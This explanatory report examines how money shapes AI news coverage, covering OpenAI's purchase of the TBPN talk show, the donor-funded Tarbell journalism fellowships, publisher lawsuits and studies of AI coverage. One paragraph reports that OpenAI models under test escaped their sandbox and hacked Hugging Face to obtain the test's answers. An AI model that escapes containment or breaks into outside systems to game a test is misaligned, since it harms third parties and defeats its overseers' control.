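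TBPN had a small audience, with about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report. Shira's Newsletter put the viewers of a typical episode at around 70,000. Coogan wanted the audience to stay small. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches*, he described a core audience of about 200,000 founders, executives and other people who matter in technology and finance, and said something would have "gone very wrong" if the show ever reached 10 million subscribers.

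OpenAI did not disclose the price. Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) cited reports of a sum in the "low hundreds of millions", and Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* says more than $100 million. TBPN expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple it in 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. A price of $100 million would be 20 times the expected 2025 revenue, or $500 for each member of Coogan's core audience. OpenAI planned to close the advertising business, according to the *Journal*, so it was buying the show for its audience, guests and hosts rather than its income.

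Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the purchase, promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She called this independence "foundational to their credibility" and said the agreement explicitly protected it. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Coogan told viewers that the show was live, so nobody could approve its contents in advance.

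The same announcement gives reasons to doubt TBPN's independence. OpenAI put TBPN in its strategy division under Chris Lehane, the chief of global affairs, who is responsible for the company's dealings with governments (OpenAI, 2026). Simo praised the hosts' "amazing comms and marketing instincts" and said she would use their talent outside the show to help bring AI to the world. Coogan and Hays are therefore supposed to comment independently on OpenAI for three hours a day and also advise it on communications. At most publishers a firewall separates the editorial and business departments, but here the same two people would work on both sides of it.

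Altman had also known Coogan for about 13 years and had invested in his first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent. TBPN said in a statement that its hosts were moving "from commentary to real impact" on how people understand the technology.

OpenAI defended the purchase in its newsletter, quoted by Soni and Lamba, by noting that large conglomerates had owned ABC, CBS and NBC, that Microsoft helped to create MSNBC, and that Bloomberg News belongs to a company that sells financial data. The comparison is partly fair, since those newsrooms have done a great deal of good reporting, but CBS also made CNET take an award away from a product CBS was suing over. The broadcasters had millions of viewers, large reporting staffs and professional rules older than any particular owner, so a closer precedent is Future, a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz started in 2021 and soon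 gave up. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, told Michigan Public that such outlets advance their owners' goals, and that viewers who see TBPN as a company mouthpiece may stop taking it seriously.

Others thought the purchase made sense. Shontell (2026), the editor in chief of *Fortune*, wrote that OpenAI had struggled with its public image for more than a year and that TBPN could help. An NBC News poll that March had found that most American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But TBPN's viewers are people who start, fund and run technology companies, not the general electorate. Some of them choose which AI models to buy, and OpenAI could reach them more cheaply by sponsoring the show.

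### TBPN since the sale

TBPN still had sponsors after the sale. The notes to an August episode, *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged*, list ten, including the payments company Ramp, the New York Stock Exchange, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike. Notes from 11 September still list several of them, though these may have been old contracts running out. Google's Gemini, which sponsored the show before the sale, is not among the ten, and a rival of OpenAI has a clear reason not to pay for OpenAI's program. TBPN also broadcast from CrowdStrike's annual conference, with CrowdStrike's chief executive as a guest, so the usual conflict of interest with advertisers remained.

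The best chance to see how TBPN treats its owner came in July. Models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, with their usual restrictions switched off, escaped their sandbox (the closed test environment) and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science's Golden Age* (2026), the half-hour cut of the 22 July show, made this its main story. Coogan said plainly that "an OpenAI cyber test escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face". He read out criticism from the head of Palo Alto Networks, who said OpenAI might have avoided the escape by first having its models check their own test environment for flaws. He also pointed out that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to defend itself because American ones refused to help.

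Coogan and a colleague, Tyler, then argued about blame. Tyler thought the model had done roughly what it was told to do, which was to find and use exploits. Coogan thought it had broken the spirit of the test, like a student who stores the answers in a permitted calculator, and he dismissed a popular joke that the model had only followed orders. Both said they needed to see the full prompt. Viewers got a decent account of a real dispute over whether a system was out of control, and the account was not especially favorable to OpenAI.

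The half-hour cut never mentions that OpenAI owns the show. The hosts may have said so elsewhere in the three-hour broadcast, and regular viewers surely know, but the short version is for people who don't watch the rest. Coogan also said that finished AI products were very cautious, citing OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which he had found "very, very careful". That may well be true, but on a sponsored show the remark would need a label. Later in the episode, Hays advised viewers who hear a venture capitalist's opinion to look up the firm's investments first, to "understand their biases".

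One episode can't establish a pattern, and this was a weak test of independence because every other outlet had the story too. Ignoring it would have hurt TBPN's credibility more than covering it. A damaging story about OpenAI that TBPN broke itself would be stronger evidence, but it was never a show that broke such stories. Elizabeth Spiers, who co-founded Gawker, said at the time of the sale that the hosts generally believed most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. Columbia Journalism Review finds that their analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and quotes Hays on the Hugging Face incident: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions". He might easily have said that in 2025, when the show belonged to him. OpenAI may have changed TBPN very little because the show already suited it.

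The choice of guests would be a better place to look for a change. Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would keep appearing. The show's notes aren't enough to check this, because they advertise the same four famous guests (Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Mark Cuban) before and after the sale. Checking it would require counting the guests from Anthropic, Google and Meta in the six months before and the six months after April.

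### Other owners with stakes in AI

Jeff Bezos owns *The Washington Post* and is one of Amazon's largest shareholders. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which also has a licensing deal with the *Post*. Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate in 2024, but that decision concerned the opinion page, and no comparable intervention in its AI reporting has come to light. Marc Benioff owns *Time* and runs Salesforce, which sells AI to businesses. Investors also produce their own shows. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, which in September 2026 responded to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the danger of AI with an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One host called the researcher's warning "just vibes". Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested billions of dollars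 in AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. Listeners to such shows at least know that the hosts make their living from the industry, whereas *Post* readers have to remember Bezos's stake in Amazon.

### Why a lawsuit is a commercial interest too

Some publishers sued instead of signing licensing deals. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked for billions of dollars in damages. Ziff Davis and several others followed, as did a group of newspapers owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. These outlets are not necessarily independent just because OpenAI pays them nothing.

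But a publisher that sues has a financial interest in how judges, juries and the public see the company. A story showing that ChatGPT repeats articles word for word helps its case, and so, though less directly, does a public view of AI companies as reckless. The *Times* spent $10.8 million on this litigation in 2024. Tofel calls the AI companies newsrooms' adversaries in court and says that some newsrooms' survival may depend on the outcome. An honest reporter at such a publisher could still be surrounded by colleagues who hope OpenAI loses.

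A publisher suing OpenAI can also benefit from its success. Many such cases end in a settlement that includes a license, and a publisher expecting one would want OpenAI to stay rich enough to pay. Ziff Davis, as noted, is suing while it remains open to licensing. Publishers also sue one AI company and sign with another. The *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, and two of News Corp's companies sued the AI search firm Perplexity a few months after News Corp signed with OpenAI. An outlet can therefore have a reason to flatter one AI company and attack its rival.

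Lawsuits also can't explain all the coverage that looks hostile. The *Times* published Kevin Roose's column about Sydney ten months before it sued OpenAI. It now discloses the lawsuit in its articles on OpenAI, and outlets with deals disclose those, so readers can at least take both into account.

### How to test whether deals change coverage

No published study appears to compare coverage of OpenAI by outlets with and without deals. Comparing their current coverage would not show whether deals affect it, because outlets that already like AI may be more willing to sign. A better study would track the same outlets before and after they signed, and compare the change with that at outlets that neither signed with OpenAI nor sued it. Outlets that sued would need a separate group.

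Suppose researchers count the share of each group's OpenAI stories that report a criticism or a risk. These figures are invented:

| Outlets | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with OpenAI | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Neither signed nor sued | 42% | 50% | +8 points |
| Sued OpenAI | 45% | 60% | +15 points |

The outlets with deals barely changed, but everyone else became more critical, perhaps because OpenAI gave them more to criticize. The estimated effect of a deal is the signers' change minus the change at the outlets with no stake:

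−2 − 8 = −10 points.

The difference between the outlets that signed deals and those that sued is −17 points, but part of it comes from the lawsuits, so it can't all be attributed to the deals.

The coders should not know which outlet an article came from, so someone would have to remove the outlet's name, the byline and any note about a deal or a lawsuit. Tone is hard to code reliably, as the metaverse study found, so the coders should score simpler features, such as whether an article quotes anyone outside the company or mentions that a model failed a safety test. Stories that never ran are harder to count. Researchers could follow the study of banks and newspapers by listing events that an outlet could have covered, such as a safety researcher's resignation or a failed test, and recording which outlets reported each one.

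Comparing a newsroom's stories about OpenAI with its stories about Anthropic would also help. If a newspaper becomes gentler toward every AI company after signing with OpenAI, the cause is more likely to be a new editor than the contract. The comparison should exclude the months just before a signing, since an outlet might soften its coverage while it negotiates. If the argument about renewals is right, any effect should grow as each contract nears its end.

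The main obstacle to studying how these deals affect coverage is the small number of publishers. There are thousands of articles, but one contract covers all of News Corp's newspapers, and an editor's decision at headquarters could affect them all. With perhaps twenty or thirty separate deals, a study could detect a ten-point change but would probably miss a two-point one. The effect of grants would be even harder to measure, because the dozens of newsrooms that took them are mostly local and probably rarely write about OpenAI.

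## Money from AI's critics: the Tarbell fellowships

OpenAI and other organizations with a stake in the AI debate pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit, pays reporters to cover AI at other companies' news outlets. Most of its money comes from donors who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so any influence they have would probably push reporters to focus more on AI's dangers.

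### What Tarbell does

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator. Tarbell's main program is a one-year fellowship. Fellows spend three months studying AI and journalism, then work for nine months as full-time reporters in a newsroom, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, a page for applicants. The same page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

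*Time* has hosted four Tarbell fellows. Bloomberg, The Verge, The Information, *The Guardian*, the *Los Angeles Times* and NBC News have also hosted fellows. Semafor took one but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

In a 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center also described paid residencies for senior writers and grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual reporting projects. It owns Transformer, the publication that compared the Hagey and Hao books on OpenAI. Transformer says its funders have no say over its articles, but Tarbell employs its editor, so there is no outside newsroom between them.

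Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations from 11 funders between 2022 and September 2026, nearly all of it from four of them.

| Funder | Who is behind it | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $23.1 million | 89% |
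| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | The effective altruism movement | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | A nonprofit that warns about AI's dangers | $150,000 | 0.6% |

Effective altruism is a loose movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think AI could destroy humanity if its makers are careless.

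### The NBC story

In October 2025, NBC News published a story by its Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized it. Other outlets covered the same dispute that month. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small group called Encode, had accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of a state bill on AI transparency. Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025) reported that OpenAI had sent two subpoenas in August, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk.

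*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor in December, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter of an NBC article. As far as Tani learned, OpenAI did not object to anything in the reporting. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the article and also one of Tarbell's funders, and NBC then quietly added a note disclosing the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, so the account of its complaint comes from Tani's sources, but the Examiner also mentioned NBC's note.

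Crosson said that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of responding to the findings. He had a point, since who pays a reporter doesn't make a story false. OpenAI has plenty of lawyers and press officers, and it would probably have raised a serious error first if it had found one.

But OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the funding. The institute's $150,000 is too small a share of Tarbell's budget to buy much influence, even if the share was somewhat larger in 2025, before the latest donations. Readers can judge that only if they know about the money, and they will be more suspicious of a note added after a complaint than of one included from the start.

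### What the critics can show

Tarbell's critics say its donors are buying attention for their cause. They have some reason for suspicion, because *Politico* reported in 2023 that a group backed by Open Philanthropy was paying for similar fellowships for people working on AI in Democratic Senate offices.

The Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, but it published no counts. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm, models that mislead users, deepfakes, students cheating with AI, and data centers' electricity use. People who fear human extinction don't usually worry about the last two, and an ordinary technology reporter could have written any of these stories. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues on the same desks,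 so its review can't show that fellows were unusually negative.

It also mentioned another explanation, that negative headlines draw more readers. An editor who wants clicks and a donor worried about AI would like many of the same articles.

By June 2026 a hostile newsletter, Dossier, had gone further with the headline *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. A price per article doesn't measure slant, and no one appears to have published a count of how many of the fellows' stories were critical, or of whom. A researcher could start with the supported stories on Tarbell's website and compare each fellow's work with that of staff reporters at the same outlet. Selection would still affect that comparison, because people who apply to Tarbell already want to write about AI.

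The best outside judgment so far is Tani's, which is mixed. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops and noted that some of their stories were positive about AI and others critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But Tani thought editors might want to think twice before taking in reporters paid by an organization with an ideological point of view, at a time when few people trust the media. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to comment to Tani on the arrangement because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

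### Influence that survives a firewall

Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that the outlets' own editors supervise the fellows. Even if no donor has ever influenced a story, the donors have still decided that more reporters will cover AI.

A fellowship can change what the public reads without changing the tone of a newsroom's coverage. In a hypothetical example, a technology desk publishes 200 stories a year about AI, 60 of them about its risks. A fellow adds 80 AI stories with the same mix, so 24 are about risks. The desk now publishes 84 stories about AI risk, an increase of 40%. A researcher who checked the tone of its AI coverage would find no change, because 30% of the AI stories are still about risks.

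During the dot-com boom, advertising similarly paid for hundreds of extra magazine pages on internet business without any advertiser asking for praise. Fellows may matter more at shrinking outlets. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow started work.

The fellowships' effect on AI coverage as a whole depends on how many reporters were already covering the subject. *The case for journalism on AI*, which a Tarbell employee wrote in a personal capacity, cites a colleague's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and 100 part-time. If two part-timers equal one full-timer, that is the equivalent of 70 full-time reporters, and the 16 fellows of 2025 would have added almost a quarter. The estimate looks low, and it came from people arguing that the field needed more reporters. If the true figure were 300, the fellows would have added about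 5%.

Donors also influence who the new reporters are and what they learn. Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview before any newsroom sees them, and the successful ones then spend three months on Tarbell's course. Tarbell says on its website, which the Washington Examiner quoted, that it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". However, an early recruiting notice, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, described journalism as a career "neglected by those interested in reducing risks from advanced AI". In its appeal to donors, Tarbell listed skepticism among journalists as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough. Those donors probably expected reporters who studied the evidence to become more worried.

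The same Tarbell employee said that journalism is not advocacy and advised people who just wanted to spread their conclusions to do something else. When a reader objected that skeptical articles about AI were good journalism, the employee largely agreed, which is some evidence that the staff don't want only one kind of story. Training can also lead reporters in either direction, since someone who understands safety tests can more easily notice when a company exaggerates a warning.

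Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said that fellows who interviewed him were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. He was recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell at the time, so one of the fellows' sources had also helped to fund them. In September 2026 Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, a site for charitable grants, including this grant, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

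Whether extra reporters distort coverage depends on what the coverage would have been without them. Tarbell argues that even good technology desks prioritize model releases and funding deals, which make news every day, and that few newsrooms can afford long investigations. CNET's owners cut its news and science staff in favor of subjects that earned commissions, so the number of reporters on a beat was already a commercial decision. Donors who fund more AI reporters may be correcting a commercial bias or adding a different one. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 suggest that newsrooms needed more people who could cover AI safety, but they don't show how many.

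Funders also disagree about which of AI's dangers reporters should cover. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, gives its own AI fellows up to $25,000 each. It accused technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" when it announced nine new fellows in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Its fellows will investigate surveillance, governments' use of AI and the building of data centers. Tarbell and the Pulitzer Center both pay for critical reporting on AI, but their fellows would probably produce quite different stories.

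### A larger fund

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) compared this with about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few may be in the millions.

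NPR's "Power and Influence" desk received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that NPR launched with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000. Roose wrote the 2023 column about Sydney, and Newton was among the writers who took Claude Mythos seriously in April. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had worked with Newton's newsletter before and had not interfered with editorial decisions. That experience is relevant, but Roose's show had just received the $480,000 when he described it.

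The new fund gives Tarbell more influence over which subjects get covered than the fellowships do. Its published priorities, reproduced in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), include holding the leading AI companies to account, lobbying and campaign money, incidents involving AI, Chinese AI, the labor market, and "AI's transformative potential", which leaves room for favorable stories. Recipients make all the editorial decisions, but a newsroom that wants $500,000 will naturally propose something on the list.

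Nonprofit newsrooms commonly accept money on such terms. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News, allows donations for coverage of particular topics as long as the newsroom keeps full authority over what it publishes. Tarbell's grants are ordinary by that standard. Editor & Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* reported that in November 2026 the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organization, published guidance for funders whose donors, board members or staff have ties to organizations that their grantees cover. Tarbell had faced that problem at NBC a year earlier.

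### Compared with OpenAI's grants

A week before Tarbell's announcement, OpenAI promised another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI program for local newsrooms, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Tarbell's commitment is the same size, but it pays reporters to write about AI, including about companies its donors worry about, while OpenAI's pays for AI software and specialists. If a donor's views do affect coverage, Tarbell's grants would affect it more directly.

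Unlike OpenAI, whose gifts can win it customers and goodwill, Tarbell's donors have no product to sell to newsrooms. They want more attention to AI's dangers, and many also want governments to regulate AI. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that the organization's work rests on a "common-sense view" that AI has enormous potential and could also pose unprecedented risks. Bajekal is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted more Tarbell fellows than most outlets.

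The donors do have some commercial interests. Tani described Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz among the others. By Tofel's count, Anthropic itself had given newsrooms nothing, but two of its early investors are behind almost all of Tarbell's money. A damaging story about OpenAI could therefore help a company in which Tarbell's donors have invested, whatever their motives for giving. The fellows' stories criticizing Anthropic are some reassurance.

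Readers can look up both sets of grants. Tarbell names anyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. OpenAI also announces its gifts, which reach local newspapers through nonprofits. Because both sets of grants pass through an intermediary, readers may see only the intermediary's name.

NBC's note also shows a gap in the usual rule of disclosing a donor when that donor appears in the story. The rule covered the Future of Life Institute, which gave less than 1% of Tarbell's money, but it would seldom cover Coefficient Giving, which gave 89% and rarely makes news itself, although it funds many of the AI safety groups that reporters quote. A short note on every fellow's article, naming Tarbell and its largest donor, would fix this with little effort.

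Such notes could become complicated at *The Seattle Times*. It was one of the first newspapers to receive money from OpenAI and Microsoft for an AI specialist, and Tarbell now lists it as a partner newsroom. A complete disclosure on one of its stories about OpenAI might have to mention both the companies' money and the Tarbell partnership.

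## What studies of AI coverage find

A few vivid cases, such as CNET's loan articles or the Sydney column, can give a misleading idea of AI coverage as a whole. Media researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of AI articles and coded them by fixed rules, a method called content analysis. Their studies did not record what each outlet earned from AI companies, so they can't test a commercial explanation directly. But each commercial pressure should affect coverage in its own way, and researchers can look for those effects.

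### What each pressure should produce

| Pressure | Coverage it should produce |
|---|---|
| Need for access to AI companies | Company staff as the main sources, and milder language |
| Advertising and affiliate commissions | Many stories about products, few about their makers' failures |
| Pursuit of clicks | Alarm, or amazement, especially at free sites |
| Subscribers who work in business | Stress on economic benefits |
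| Donors worried about AI | More stories about risk |

Some of these pressures push in opposite directions, so the average tone of coverage is hard to interpret. If an outlet softened half its stories to keep its access to companies and sharpened the other half to attract clicks, its average tone might look neutral. The sources quoted, the subjects covered and the differences between outlets are therefore more informative than whether AI coverage is positive overall.

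Every pattern expected from commercial incentives could also have a cause unrelated to them. Reporters may quote company staff because those staff know the product best, and alarming stories may become more common because AI has become more dangerous.

### Company products and company sources

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial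 intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that government sources were a sixth as common as industry ones, and that 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

Access and advertising would both produce coverage like this, but so would staff shortages, and Brennen pointed out that outlets had been cutting their science and technology reporters. There are also no similar figures for new cars or medicines to compare the count with, so it can't show whether business news treated AI companies more gently than other industries.

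Quoting more professors might not have helped much. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* tracked news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and in the United States, and found that a very small group received most of them. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) report in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that the top ten received about 70% of the mentions in each country, and that the press favored experts with industry ties over those based at universities.

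Industry also dominated coverage in Chile. In *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025) used software to identify topics, names and critical terms in nearly 7,000 articles that four newspapers published between 2008 and 2023. Industry and technology were prominent topics, American technology companies were highly visible, and criticism was rare but growing. Newspapers in Santiago have less opportunity than those in New York to trade favors with Californian companies, but the researchers note that newspapers in poorer countries often have fewer resources, which may lead them to repeat foreign coverage, and that they tend to follow stories about economic growth.

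The growth in criticism is harder to interpret because the researchers' database held only one of the four newspapers, the conservative *El Mercurio*, until December 2019. Some of the change over time may reflect the addition of the other three.

### 208 articles from the year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined how the sources in news articles about AI related to the articles' tone. It covered the 208 articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published online between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022 and that discussed AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 points, including whether benefits or costs dominated. On a test batch, their agreement generally scored above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

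Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The balance depended heavily on whether an article quoted invested sources. They counted university researchers talking about their own systems as invested.

| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
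| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap between 71% and 12% is much too large to be due to chance, even though the groups are small. Articles that quoted politicians or officials also stressed costs more often than benefits. Activists were the most critical sources, but only eight of the 208 articles quoted one.

The share of articles in which costs dominated also varied by newspaper: 50% in the *Post*, 43% in the *Times* and 27% in the *Journal*. Jeff Bezos already owned the *Post*, so having an owner with a technology fortune evidently did not guarantee favorable coverage of AI. However, 48 articles are a small sample, and Amazon had not yet agreed to invest in OpenAI.

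The *Journal*'s results fit Stiglitz's argument that the business press comes to share its subscribers' outlook. The paper published more than twice as many articles stressing AI's benefits as articles stressing its costs, and it wrote about economic benefits more than the other two papers did. A 2020 study by Vergeer likewise found that Dutch business newspapers were more favorable to AI than national newspapers. The *Journal* still criticized the industry's claims, as in a June 2022 article that Karen Hao co-wrote, headlined in part "Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality".

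### Why sources and tone may share a cause

A link between invested sources and favorable stories doesn't show that the sources made the stories favorable, because the subject of a story can determine both whom the reporter calls and how the story sounds. A reporter covering a new translation tool will call the company and mostly describe what the tool does. If the story is about a wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match, the reporter will call lawyers and campaigners and mostly describe harm.

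Invented numbers show how far this could go. Suppose that 85% of product stories and 5% of all other AI stories stress benefits, no matter whom they quote. If 80% of the articles that quote only invested sources are product stories, the share of those articles stressing benefits is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%.

If only 10% of the articles without invested sources are product stories, their share is

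0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 5% = 13%.

These figures are close to those that Vicsek and colleagues found, even though the sources in this example had no effect on tone. A reporter's opinion can also affect the choice of sources, because a reporter who already admires a product may not look for a critic.

The reporter's own judgment also matters. In the 11 articles that quoted only invested sources but still stressed costs, the journalists voiced the criticism themselves. They did so in 38% of the *Times*'s articles that quoted only invested sources, but in only 7% of the *Journal*'s.

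Xu's merger study controlled for subject by comparing two newspapers' articles on the same deal. Researchers could do the same with AI by comparing articles about a single model release that quoted someone outside the company with those that didn't. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that an article quoting only a product's makers will probably be favorable. Readers can treat such sourcing as a warning sign whether or not it causes the favorable tone.

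### More talk of danger after ChatGPT

Free news sites are a good place to test whether the pursuit of clicks drives coverage toward alarm, because what they earn from readers depends mostly on visits. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

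Software labeled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of the labels that were for warnings roughly tripled.

Longer articles could explain part of the rise. Articles in the second period mentioned AI about a third more often, so each had more chances to include a sentence about danger. But danger also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which longer articles wouldn't cause.

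Readers would have noticed the rise in the number of articles mentioning danger more than the rise in their share of coverage. The sample held 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it, and the number that mentioned danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at its pre-launch level of 37.7%, the number would still have reached 317, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

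Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was protecting people from some other danger, or the risk was unclear or balanced by benefits.

Some of the new danger was real, since chatbots had made it easier to cheat on exams and write fraudulent emails. But sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of those the readers examined. Vague threats are better evidence of click-seeking than specific ones, because they can frighten people without giving them anything to check. However, scientists and technology executives were also issuing broad warnings that spring, and any newspaper would have reported them.

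*Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examines AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It found that these prestigious newspapers were more critical of AI than the usual complaints about hype suggest. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, a pattern the study calls "open-ended technological inevitability".

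Magalhães argues that this approach ended up "serving the interests of Big Tech" because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. A critical tone therefore doesn't guarantee independence from companies, since a columnist can call AI as dangerous as the atomic bomb and still persuade readers that nobody can stop it. But a journalist who predicted in 2023 that AI would spread quickly was correct, so it can be hard to tell from an article whether it favors a company's interests or is right about its product.

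Bareis (2026) is more critical of the press in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of company websites, statements by Silicon Valley figures and *New York Times* articles. Bareis concluded that privileged insiders and a media frenzy together drove the hype about chatbots. This conflicts with Magalhães and Smit less than it seems to, since a newspaper can add to a frenzy by publishing many skeptical articles.

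### Is AI news unusually negative?

North American reporters write more negatively than reporters elsewhere about AI, but also about almost everything else. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that came up in a search for "AI" but were mainly about something else. They had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, label each article as negative, neutral or positive and summarize its moral in a sentence.

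The models rated about 33% of North American articles on AI as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But they rated an even larger share of North American articles on other subjects as negative, about 41%.

North American articles were also 15 points more likely to draw a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk, greed or bias. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5 points. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a reporter worried about AI in particular will write a negative article. The comparison with other subjects is therefore more convincing.

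This result weakens the complaint that journalists single out AI for attack. It doesn't rule out commercial motives, because the Upworthy experiments found that negative headlines get slightly more clicks whatever the subject. It also can't show that these motives explain the difference between regions, because governments have far more power over the press in China than in North America.

The pattern across industries loosely fits the advertising explanation. In North America, AI stories about politics, law, media and entertainment tended to be negative, while those about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were mostly positive. Retailers and banks buy a lot of advertising. However, journalists may fear for their own jobs, which would also explain the negative stories about media.

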